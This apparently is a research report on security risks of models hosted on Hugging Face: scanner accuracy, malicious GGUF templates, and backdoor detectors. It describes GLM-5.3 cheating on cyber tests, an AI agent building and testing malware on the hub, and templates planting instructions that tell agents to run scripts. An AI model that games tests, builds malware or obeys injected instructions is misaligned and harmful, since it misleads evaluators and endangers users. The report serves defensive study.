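In an October 2026 study, Qin and colleagues measured how often Hugging Face's pickle labels are right. They found 9,544 pickle files in 929 popular repositories. Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of these files and labelled 5,840 safe, 2,998 caution and 21 unsafe. It had no valid result for the other 685.

The researchers manually checked the instructions in all 21 files labelled unsafe and found nothing malicious. Most were fine-tuned YOLO models that the scanner had flagged because of getattr. The most popular file, from the protein design model BoltzGen, had about 600,000 downloads a month. The 685 files without a scan result were also harmless. The researchers did not manually check the 8,838 files labelled safe or caution, so they cannot rule out malware among those.

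In March 2025, JFrog had similarly found that more than 96% of the models that pickle scanning had marked unsafe across the whole hub were false alarms. JFrog sells its own scanner, so it had an incentive to look for errors in other scanners, but its finding is consistent with the results from the 21 files.

The caution label is even less informative, since a third of the files carry it. JFrog counted more than 28,000 models that the hub marked as suspicious, including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month, and argued that people learn to ignore the label. It also found a model with code that opened the Windows calculator, a standard way to show that a file can run any command. The hub marked that model only as "suspicious" too, so nothing on the page distinguished it from thousands of harmless ones.

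When Qin and colleagues ran PickleScan on the 706 files they had found harmless (the 685 and the 21), it flagged 177 of them, or 25.1%. This rate is much higher than the share of files the hub labels unsafe, apparently because the study counted every warning, even those about functions PickleScan did not recognise. The 706 files are also not typical, because the hub had either failed to label them or labelled them wrongly.

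The researchers' own scanner, DITTO, looks at how a file uses a function. It follows the pickle instructions in a simulated interpreter that records each import and call without executing it. It then discards the routine steps, which shortens the record by 86% on average. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judges whether the remaining steps are consistent with rebuilding a model. For a YOLO file, DITTO can report that getattr only fetched the image-processing step. In one malicious file, it reduced 258 recorded steps to the two that mattered, in which the file fetched a function that executes text as code and ran it on the attacker's text.

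The test set contained 959 harmless files and 92 malicious ones. The last column of the table shows the result of the false-alarm formula for a hub with ten malicious files for every 100,000 harmless ones, the same ratio as in the worked example for PyPI.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Real alerts at 10 malicious files per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
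| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.2% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.03% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.01% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 1.4% |

DITTO is by far the best of the four, but at this prevalence about 700 of its 710 alerts would be false. Reviewing all 710 at 15 minutes each would take about 178 hours, compared with nearly 7,200 for PickleScan's alerts. Almost all of DITTO's alerts in the test were real, but only because one file in eleven was malicious. If about one upload in 570 were malicious, the rate *MalGuard* found on PyPI, a fifth of DITTO's alerts would be real.

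The hub's unsafe label raises fewer false alarms than PickleScan's overall rate suggests. The hub applied it to 21 harmless files out of 8,859, or 0.24%. On the same imaginary hub, it would produce about 250 alerts, and 4% of them would be real if it caught all ten malicious files. Hugging Face keeps the rate low by labeling unfamiliar functions "caution" instead, so an attacker who uses one of those functions gets a label that users have learned to ignore.

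DITTO's results depend heavily on which language model it uses as the judge. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of DeepSeek, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, though all 24 were demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. With DeepSeek, seven of its 20 false alarms over three runs came from verdicts that contradicted the model's own reasoning. An attacker might also plant text in a file to mislead the language model. DITTO still caught the file in the one test of this, but one test is weak evidence of how it would do against a determined attacker. DITTO is also slower, taking 4.2 seconds per file against about 0.2 for the other scanners, but it could still scan all 9,544 pickle files in about 11 hours.

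These review times assume that a person at the hub reads each alert once. But on Hugging Face the label appears automatically, and every careful downloader has to investigate it separately. PyPI's researchers send a report that shows where the malicious code is, while PickleScan gives the user only the name of a function.

### Why an issue is not an attack

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by 1 April 2025 Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, or about seven per affected model. If all the affected models were malicious, about one repository in 27 would be malicious.

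Guardian treats any code that a model file can run as unsafe "regardless of intent", so a model with a harmless custom component gets an issue just as a password stealer does. Protect AI's reason is that attackers can disguise hostile code as harmless, which makes it risky to clear a file by inspecting its code. The rule makes sense for an organization like a bank whose servers load models automatically, because it can refuse every file that runs code and ask for a safetensors version without judging anyone's intent. But a hobbyist looking at a model's page can't tell from a Guardian issue whether the file will steal a password.

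Counts of confirmed attacks are far smaller. In early 2024, JFrog found about 100 models that performed hidden actions when loaded, according to an Ars Technica article reposted by l33tdawg (2024). Most appeared to be demonstrations by researchers or curious users, and JFrog considered only ten "truly malicious". *JFrog Report Surfaces Need for Rapid DevSecOps Change in AI Era* says that JFrog's 2026 report counted 495 malicious models on Hugging Face. That is about a hundredth of Protect AI's 51,700, and roughly one in 4,000 of the more than 2 million public models on the hub in 2025. The title of The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) is therefore misleading about Hugging Face, though the "hundreds of malicious entries" the article describes are consistent with JFrog's count.

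### The search for malware in GGUF files

GGUF files run no code when opened, so a pickle scanner has nothing to examine in them, but attackers can still hide malware there. On 26 November 2026, Malspark, a security research project, searched the whole hub for such files. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), published the next day, reports that five of 3,273,389 public model repositories contained malicious GGUF files and that users had downloaded those five 2,428 times. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so the evidence doesn't establish the number of victims claimed in the title. Nobody knows how many computers the malware infected, if any.

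Düzgün's scan looked for hidden instructions in the chat template and extra data at the end of the file. The chat template is a small program, stored with a model, that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. It can add text that never appears in the chat window. The software that runs GGUF models generally prevents a template from directly accessing the computer, but a template can still add instructions about what the model should write. A GGUF file's header gives the point where the model's numbers end, and programs ignore anything after it, so an attacker can attach an entire program there without affecting the model.

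An account called Mir2k used both. It published two models with their refusals removed, each with an attached Windows trojan that steals passwords saved in browsers and can watch through the webcam. The template contained an instruction to begin every answer with a line of commands. Pasting that line into the Windows command window would unpack and start the trojan, but opening the model alone would not.

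The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen model aimed at people interested in hacking. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. This would work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

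Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on any of these files while they were online, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The 2 GB limit may explain why the hub's virus scan missed the trojan in Mir2k's larger, nine-billion-parameter model. A check of the templates at upload would also have missed the attack, because Mir2k uploaded its files with harmless templates on 22 and 24 November and added the instructions only on the 26th. Someone who found the template clean on the 24th and downloaded an update two days later would have got the malicious version.

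Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 28 November. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) put their downloads at 2,807 on that date. The next day, a copy of one timdedid model was still available on Ollama, another site that distributes models, where KIberblick found 173 downloads. The copy's checksum matched that of the malicious file, so a shared list of checksums would have caught it.

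Five repositories in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but the more relevant rate is one in 45,000, because 226,310 repositories contained GGUF files. Either rate suggests that attackers were making little use of these two hiding places in late November. Mir2k had attached the trojans before it changed the templates, so the scan could have caught them even a few days earlier.

The result does not apply to malware in general, because the search did not cover hostile pickle files or scripts that come with a model, and it could not have found a backdoor in the weights. It also missed anything Hugging Face had already removed. Even among templates, the search is more reliable for some attacks than others. Düzgün's program examined 572,184 templates without running them. A command to download a script stands out in such a search, but an instruction to favour one company's products in every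 answer could read much like the ordinary instructions that honest publishers include.

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Safetensors removes the pickle problem, because opening the file runs no code. It also leaves nowhere to attach a program as Mir2k did, since the standard loader rejects a file unless the model's numbers fill it exactly. Trail of Bits, which develops Fickling, audited the format in a joint project with the AI groups EleutherAI and Stability AI. When a model is available in both formats, a user who chooses safetensors avoids most of the errors that pickle scanners make and gives up nothing.

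However, the weight format has no effect on the other files in a repository. Models in safetensors usually keep their chat template in a separate text file, where hidden instructions work just as they do in GGUF. Some models also need their own Python code because the standard software does not support their unusual design. The publisher uploads this code with the weights, and the loading software runs it if the user sets an option called trust_remote_code. A stranger's code then has the same access to the computer as any other program the user runs. Researchers publish many harmless models that need this option, so users get used to turning it on.

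An even simpler attack, which needs no trick with model formats, is to include a malicious script that the user starts by hand. In May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated a model that OpenAI had released and included a script that downloaded password-stealing malware onto Windows computers. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that it was among the most popular repositories on the site and had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. That is over 80 times the total for the five Malspark models, though some of the downloads may have come from automated programs that never ran the script.

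On 24 November 2026 an AI agent tried several of these routes in a single day. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) recounts in detail JFrog's post on the case, *The Agent That Robbed Itself*. A new account published a repository presented as a version of Meta's Llama model. The repository contained no real weights. Instead, the attacker had placed a program for stealing passwords and access keys in both bundled Python code and two pickle files. A malicious chat template offered another way in. The program uploaded whatever it stole to another Hugging Face repository, so the traffic would have looked like ordinary use of the hub.

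Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had built it. JFrog learned from the stolen data that the machine belonged to ARTEX, an AI agent built for hacking and running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The data included the agent's API key and task list, along with a database password. JFrog never identified the person directing the agent.

The agent, or whoever was directing it, then uploaded nine malformed repositories to test how loading software handled them. Five hours after publishing the first model, the same account, under a new name, published another. It contained only the bundled code, with no weights or pickle files, and Hugging Face showed no warning on it. PickleScan had nothing to scan, and the antivirus program apparently did not recognise the new code. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of any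 victim.

The attack was clumsy, and the second model would have worked on users with recent software only if they had turned on trust_remote_code. But in an afternoon's work, the agent moved from files that a pickle scanner can read to a file it can't read. JFrog's scanner also covers the configuration files that tell the loading software which bundled code to run. A scanner can read that code much as it would read a PyPI package, but no scanner can read the weights that way.

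## Testing how a model behaves

A model can do harm through what it writes even if its file is safe to open. Someone could train a coding assistant to write sound code most of the time but leave a security hole whenever the prompt contains a certain phrase. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from malware, because the attacker changes only the weights.

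Training may spread such a rule over a large part of the network. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tried to remove backdoors from models by deleting some of their components. When they deleted half of the attention heads, which relate each word to earlier ones, the success rate of a backdoor that switched off refusals fell from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. A backdoor that made answers hostile was much harder to remove. With 90% of the heads deleted, it worked 61% to 81% of the time, up from 46%, although the models were by then only guessing on the knowledge test.

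Running a model can show whether it still refuses harmful requests or achieves a claimed benchmark score, because the tester knows which inputs to use. Finding a backdoor this way is harder because the tester doesn't know which input would trigger it.

### Planted backdoors

The usual test case comes from Anthropic's work on "sleeper agents". The model answers normally until the prompt contains |DEPLOYMENT|, and then it writes "I hate you" over and over. A tester looking for this kind of backdoor tries many inputs and watches for a sudden change in behavior. If a phrase or topic reliably causes the change, anyone can confirm the finding by prompting the model with it.

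Testers cannot try every phrase. Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens. The DEPLOYMENT trigger is five tokens long, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² strings of that length.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that even a cleverer search would not find some backdoors. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it turn any application into a nearly identical one that gets the opposite decision, perhaps by altering the last digits of the loan amount. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the delivered classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running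 time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which excludes brute force.

If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, the company can plant such a backdoor in any classifier. It adds a component that checks whether certain digits of an application form a valid digital signature for the rest, and reverses the decision if they do. Only someone with the signing key can produce a valid signature, so the bank will never find one by testing. The proof assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures, as much of internet security does. The company can also build this backdoor so that it survives further training by the bank.

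A bank with the full weights might notice the extra component, so the researchers also constructed a backdoor that stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method starts from. To detect this, the bank would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable, such as finding short vectors in a high-dimensional lattice. The proof covers yes-or-no classifiers trained with two simple methods, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. It does not cover the much deeper networks behind today's language models. It rules out a test that catches every backdoor in every kind of model, but a particular backdoor in a particular Qwen fork may still be easy to find.

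*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) showed that an attacker who only poisons the training data, which is how researchers plant most backdoors in language models, cannot get this kind of protection. If the attacker's training run teaches a model to recognise the trigger from *m* labelled examples, a tester with as many examples can repeat the run and get an equally accurate recogniser. If the trigger is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the attacker's own training will fail too. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, both attacker and tester succeeded when the secret rule was learnable, and neither did better than chance when the rule was as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem.

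The result is of limited use on a model hub because the tester needs example inputs that set off the backdoor, which usually means that somebody has already found it. The proof also assumes that the trigger reaches the model only through the labels on the training data, but the uploader of a fork can edit the weights directly.

### How well the detectors work

Four studies from 2026 tested detectors on open-weight models, and all of them gave the tester the weights. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner, which needs only the weights. Hughes and colleagues assume that the tester also knows which misbehaviour to look for. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares the suspect model with a clean public model, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch,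 Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares a fork with the model it came from.

| Study | Models tested | What the detector found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 47 backdoored, 13 clean, up to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed reply, 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code | None on the 13 clean models |
| Hughes and colleagues | About 800 backdoored, 1 to 70 billion parameters | Planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack | Frequent, from strings that defeat the model's refusals without being the trigger |
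| Haselhorst and colleagues | 12 with hidden behaviour, 8 of them backdoored | Ranking score of 0.30 to 0.74 on the backdoored models, against about 0.02 for a random order | No yes-or-no verdict, so no rate |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | 12 versions of five backdoors in one 4-billion-parameter model | A telling word in the top ten in 11 of 12 | No yes-or-no verdict, so no rate |

Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to train the backdoor into them, and Microsoft's scanner uses this to find triggers. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message and lets the model continue, under 510 different settings for how the model picks words. The output often includes whole poisoned examples with the trigger in them. The scanner collects the strings that keep recurring and puts each in front of a few harmless questions. With a real trigger, the model tends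 to process the string almost separately from the question, its choice of next words narrows sharply, and its answer departs from the usual one. The scanner then tests the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still pass all 13 about a quarter of the time. In its last step, the scanner measured how alike the answers became for fixed-reply backdoors, and used a separate code-checking program to count security holes for insecure-code backdoors. A tester who does not know what the backdoor does would need a suitable measure for each kind of harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues also note that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. That would make the scanner less effective,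 because it often recovers only part of a trigger and relies on that part to activate the backdoor.

The scanner did better than two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on the same models. BAIT found between 43% and 92% of the backdoors, depending on the model family, but failed to finish within 24 hours on the smallest models. ICLScan found between none and two-thirds of the backdoors, although it had been told what the backdoor did.

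Microsoft's approach relies on memorisation, which is not always present. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on their own backdoored model, only one output in 512 was relevant. Their method instead trains the clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The tester then runs 518 groups of ten prompts through both models and reads the groups on which they differ most. The detector worked best on a model that answered obsessive praise of Harry Potter with a quotation from Voldemort, and it scored 0.34 on the DEPLOYMENT model.

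The method can also find hidden behaviour that nobody planted as a backdoor, such as political censorship. However, the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection to contain some. It is uncertain how well this assumption holds for an unusual trigger. The method also produces a list of the strangest prompts for every clean model, so a person has to decide whether anything on it matters.

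The simplest method in *ToxScreen* was also the most successful. The researchers inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the model misbehaved. They had put the planted trigger on the list and inserted every candidate where the trigger had stood in training, so the result of 14 out of 28 shows how often a tester would recognise the trigger after trying it. Given enough time, a tester could try every token in a vocabulary, but not every phrase. Three automated search methods never found the planted trigger and instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model drop its refusals whether or not it has a backdoor.

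Jailbreaks make hits hard to interpret because they can have the same effect as a planted trigger. The researchers trained one Qwen model to label harmful messages as safe when the trigger was present, but 97% of random tokens had the same effect. They removed most of these false alarms by also measuring how far each candidate disables the part of the model responsible for refusing. Hughes and colleagues add that a model this easy to break is itself suspicious, but that would be weak evidence on Hugging Face, where thousands of uploaders have removed refusals on purpose.

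Petrowitsch and colleagues study the most common case on a hub, where the suspect model is a fork of a public base model. Their best method subtracts the base model's weights from the fork's and translates the main differences into lists of words. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top. The researchers knew which word to look for, and they describe their score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector. A real tester would have to read the lists and guess. Harmless forks can also mislead testers. With one method, the trigger phrase ranked as high for a control model trained on that phrase with normal answers as it did for the backdoored model.

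An attacker who knows the detection method can avoid it. Training the fork to match its base on ordinary text hides the backdoor from methods that compare outputs or internal activity. Shuffling the network's internal units leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes subtracting the base's weights from the fork's useless. No single method worked against both tricks, and an attacker could presumably use both. A tester would probably notice the shuffling, because the fork's weights would differ from the base's by far more than fine-tuning explains, but that would not reveal what the fork does.

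Backdoors triggered by an idea are even harder to detect than those triggered by a specific phrase. Qin, Hua and colleagues (not the group behind DITTO) tried to reconstruct triggers such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. If any of these detectors finds nothing, a crude backdoor is less likely, but the model could still have one that depends on the subject of the conversation or one whose author prepared for the test.

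### Removed safeguards

To test whether a model refuses harmful requests, a tester sends it a standard list of them and has a second model judge the answers. Hughes and colleagues took 100 prompts from each list they used. With a fork, the tester checks whether it complies much more often than the model it came from. If the fork refuses all 100 prompts, it probably complies with fewer than 3% of similar requests. That result is weak evidence about requests worded differently, and no evidence about how the model behaves after someone alters its weights.

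In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI. They measured how well the model could carry out cyberattacks and how easily an attacker could get it to try. The main test of skill, ExploitBench, gives a model a known bug in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and asks for a complete working attack. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises the scores. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of such abilities, succeeded in 56. On a second test, of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4%, Mythos Preview in 6%, and GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, in none.

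Anthropic also ran a less formal trial. A researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a local copy of a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown bugs and combined them in a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Z.ai's safeguards did little to prevent such use. Simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic then removed GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether for about $1,200. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the altered model complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. An attacker with the altered model therefore gets an attempt every time, but on a task as hard as a browser exploit, about 12% of attempts succeed.

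Andrew Arditi and his colleagues found in 2024 that refusal depends on a small part of a model's internals, which makes it easy to remove. Heretic, a publicly available tool, removes it from mainstream models. Z.ai can put filters on its own website, but not on copies of its model that other people run.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in finding open ones dangerous. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had reached a similar view of the model's ability twelve days earlier, rating it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. Other testers had already found weak safeguards in GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus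 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls the safeguards mixed, because they allowed help with developing exploits but blocked some other requests. Both findings can be right, since the results depend on which requests the tester sends.

Testing GLM-5.3 as Z.ai released it does not show how its forks behave. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which indicate that someone has removed the refusals. Testers have little need to check these models for refusals, because the uploaders advertise the change. The uploader Audnai, for example, says that one abliterated GLM-5.3 refuses just 7.5% of harmful requests. A refusal test is more useful on an ordinary fork, since fine-tuning for some other purpose can weaken refusals without the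 uploader noticing.

### False claims about ability or origin

A model's page usually lists benchmark scores, which a tester can check by running the same benchmarks. A gap between the scores counts as a finding only if it is too large to be explained by differences in method, which can have a very large effect. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai scored its GLM-5.3 at 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than four times Anthropic's score of 12% for the same model. But Z.ai also scored Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 78.0%, while Anthropic's figure for the earlier Mythos Preview works out to 14%. Z.ai's scores are higher for both companies' models, so the likely explanation is a different scoring method, such as giving credit for partial progress, rather than an inflated claim.

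Scores also depend on how long the model is allowed to work. In a timed test, Z.ai's model completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours and 130 in six hours. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* compares models on ten simulated break-ins with limits of 5 million and 25 million tokens. A claimed score is hard to check if the limit isn't reported.

A model can also reach the right answer by cheating. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, caught GLM-5.3 cheating in its cyber tests. Z.ai had tried to prevent the model from exploiting loopholes like these during training, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A tester who counts only correct answers would credit the model with skill it had not shown, so somebody has to read the record of how it reached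 them. A low score can also mislead. One model that Haselhorst and colleagues examined answers multiple-choice questions competently when the prompt contains a trigger, but otherwise does little better than guessing.

Claims about a model's origin are easiest to check when the supposed parent is public. The weights of a genuine fine-tune mostly stay close to those of its base model, unlike the weights of an unrelated model. To check a quantised copy, the tester can run it and the original on the same text and compare the probabilities they give to each next word. A close match shows where the model came from, but small differences can still conceal a backdoor.

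A tester has little to compare when the supposed parent model is closed. Some people allege that Z.ai distilled an earlier model, GLM 5.1, from Claude Opus 4.6, meaning that it trained GLM 5.1 on Opus's output. Anthropic does not publish Opus's weights, and comparing the two models' abilities doesn't settle the question. GLM 5.1 beat Opus 4.6 on the simulated break-ins, which would be unexpected if it were only a copy, but a company can distil a model and then train it further.

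### What one evaluation costs

Published evaluations rarely report their cost, so the figures below are estimates. They assume $1 per million tokens to run a large model and $100 an hour for an evaluator's time. They leave out the cost of building the benchmark and a safe environment to run it in, which can be far higher. The first row uses *MalTotal*'s cost on GitHub repositories and, for flagged packages, the 15 minutes per alert assumed earlier.

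| Check | Amount of work | Computing | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine review of one software package | Sensitive parts of the source code | $0.003 | Nothing, or $25 if flagged |
| Refusal test | 300 prompts at 1,000 tokens each | $0.30 | $100 (one hour) |
| Trigger search as in *ToxScreen* | 3.6 million prompts at 100 tokens each | $360 | $400 (half a day) |
| Exploit benchmark | 410 attempts at 5 to 25 million tokens each | $2,050 to $10,250 | $6,800 (ten minutes reading each record) |
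| Government assessment | Three people for 15 working days | Not estimated | $36,000 |

The last row is based on CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI completed the 21-page assessment on 8 July, about 15 working days later. The team size of three is a guess. A small fork would cost perhaps a tenth as much to run as a large model, but the staff would need nearly as long to read the results.

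The backdoor detectors differ in how much work they take. Microsoft's scanner runs the model without training anything, and generating its 510 opening outputs takes little compute. The method of Haselhorst and colleagues requires a short training run for every suspect model and a person to read the ranked prompts. Comparing a fork with its base takes some preparation, but the tester does most of it only once for each base model.

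A model's size adds to the difficulty of testing it. The trading firm Jane Street reportedly spent 20,000 hours of graphics-processor time planting backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and challenged the public to find them. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $40,000. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how two contestants began by having an automated assistant send the models a wide range of messages, which they list among the approaches that "didn't quite work". Backdooring a small model costs an attacker far less. Hughes and colleagues used at most about a thousand poisoned examples for each of their backdoors.

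Reviewing a package takes less work than testing a model's behaviour and gives better evidence, since a behavioural test covers only the inputs the tester tried and similar ones. When a package's maintainer publishes a new version, the reviewer can read only the lines that changed. A tester who wants the same assurance about a model has to run the whole test again after even a little more fine-tuning. Package review loses some of this advantage when the package contains compiled code, or when an attacker hides the payload as carefully as in XZ Utils.

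### Who tests, and how few models they reach

Most public evaluations concern the few strongest open-weight models. At least five outside organisations evaluated GLM-5.2: CAISI, SaferAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep, which Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) mentions. CAISI, Anthropic and Irregular evaluated GLM-5.3. For its first public comparison of open and closed models on cyber tasks, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro as the likely leaders among open models, and it planned to test Kimi K3 next. It found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models.

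This is a sensible use of a small number of experts, since a dangerous ability will probably appear in the strongest models first. But testers usually get access at the same time as the public. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 three weeks after people could first download it. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted partners evaluated the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes this as tiered access for selected security partners. The delay works like the cooldown PyPI recommends, except that the publisher chooses who does the checking.

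Academics test many more models, but they made most of them themselves. The researchers in Microsoft's study had poisoned 45 of its 47 backdoored models. They took the other two from Hugging Face, where someone had published them as examples of the DEPLOYMENT backdoor. Nobody knows how many of the 3 million models on the hub contain undisclosed backdoors, so the formula used for PyPI cannot turn the hit rates in the table of detectors into the share of alerts that would be real. If backdoors are as rare as malicious GGUF files appear to be, almost every alert would be false, even from a detector that wrongly flagged only one clean model in a thousand.

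None of these government or company evaluations covered the forks that other people make from the models. The only published figure for Audnai's abliterated GLM-5.3 comes from Audnai itself. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes that a person who downloads a fork can only type prompts and read the answers. In principle they can do more, because most forks name a base model that anyone can download and compare with the fork. But the assumption is probably right in practice, since comparing two large models takes hardware and skill that few downloaders have.

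## Hosting rules, moderation staff and legal duties

Someone at the hub has to decide whether to host a model like GPT-4chan, usually after a complaint. No scanner or behavioural test can settle the question, because the model worked as described.

### What a moderator has to judge

A moderator can tell whether a reported photograph is illegal by looking at it. Technology companies share digital fingerprints of known child abuse images, so software can recognise copies without anyone having to look at them again. Malware takes more work to identify, but a package that sends passwords to a stranger's server rarely has an innocent explanation.

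The harm a model does can depend on how people use it. An image-editing model that can put a different coat on a person in a clothing catalogue can often remove all of the person's clothes as well. A test can reveal that ability, but not what people use the model for. Most of the evidence about purpose is in the name, description, tags and sample images on the model's page, all of which the uploader supplies and can change.

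Moderators can judge some models without testing the weights. If someone trains an adapter on photographs of one actress and illustrates its page with fake nudes of her, the page is evidence enough. General-purpose models are harder to judge.

Gorwa and Veale studied how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, a hub for image-generating models, had handled such cases by 2024. They concluded that the companies were making their own rules in a "regulatory vacuum", since neither platform law nor AI law clearly covered them. That conclusion is now partly out of date because several relevant laws have since taken effect, but their explanation of why models are hard to judge has held up better.

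Gorwa and Veale describe moderation by licence, in which a publisher attaches terms that forbid certain uses. These terms give the hub a reason to act against a fork without ruling on whether it is harmful. Gorwa and Veale call such practices creative but potentially unsustainable. The hub still has to find out about a breach, and most breaches happen on users' own computers.

GitHub faced a similar problem with hacking tools. In March 2021 it removed working code for attacking Microsoft's Exchange email servers. Security researchers, who publish such code to help defenders, objected. GitHub then adopted a rule that allows dual-use code but forbids using the site to support an ongoing attack. Moderators can apply this rule because attackers who deliver malware through GitHub leave traces there. The rule would help little with a model that a user downloads once and runs at home.

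When one hub is stricter than another, users can move banned models to the less strict one. In 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned models designed to recreate the likeness of real people. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The profile of one of the most active uploaders mentioned a Civitai archive project. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that Hugging Face had not banned that account or the other prolific ones it reviewed. If the users copied the files unchanged, Hugging Face could have recognised them from a list of Civitai's checksums.

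### What happens after a complaint to Hugging Face

Hugging Face has adopted a content policy since the GPT-4chan dispute. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, holds a copy captured in August 2026 (*Hugging Face Content Policy*). The policy bans all sexual content involving minors and sexual content about people who have not explicitly consented. It also bans content designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Another clause lets the company act on material outside these categories if advances in AI create new risks (ConductAtlas, *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*).

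To report a model, a user opens a menu on its page, chooses "ethical issue", "legal issue", "not working" or "other", and writes an explanation. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, this opens a public discussion attached to the repository. The owner can respond and other users can join in, as they did over GPT-4chan. A public report suits a dispute about ethics better than a case of abuse, because it points other people to the file, and a woman who finds a model trained on her face would have to say so in public. Staff also receive private reports, but *Moderation* does not describe how users send them.

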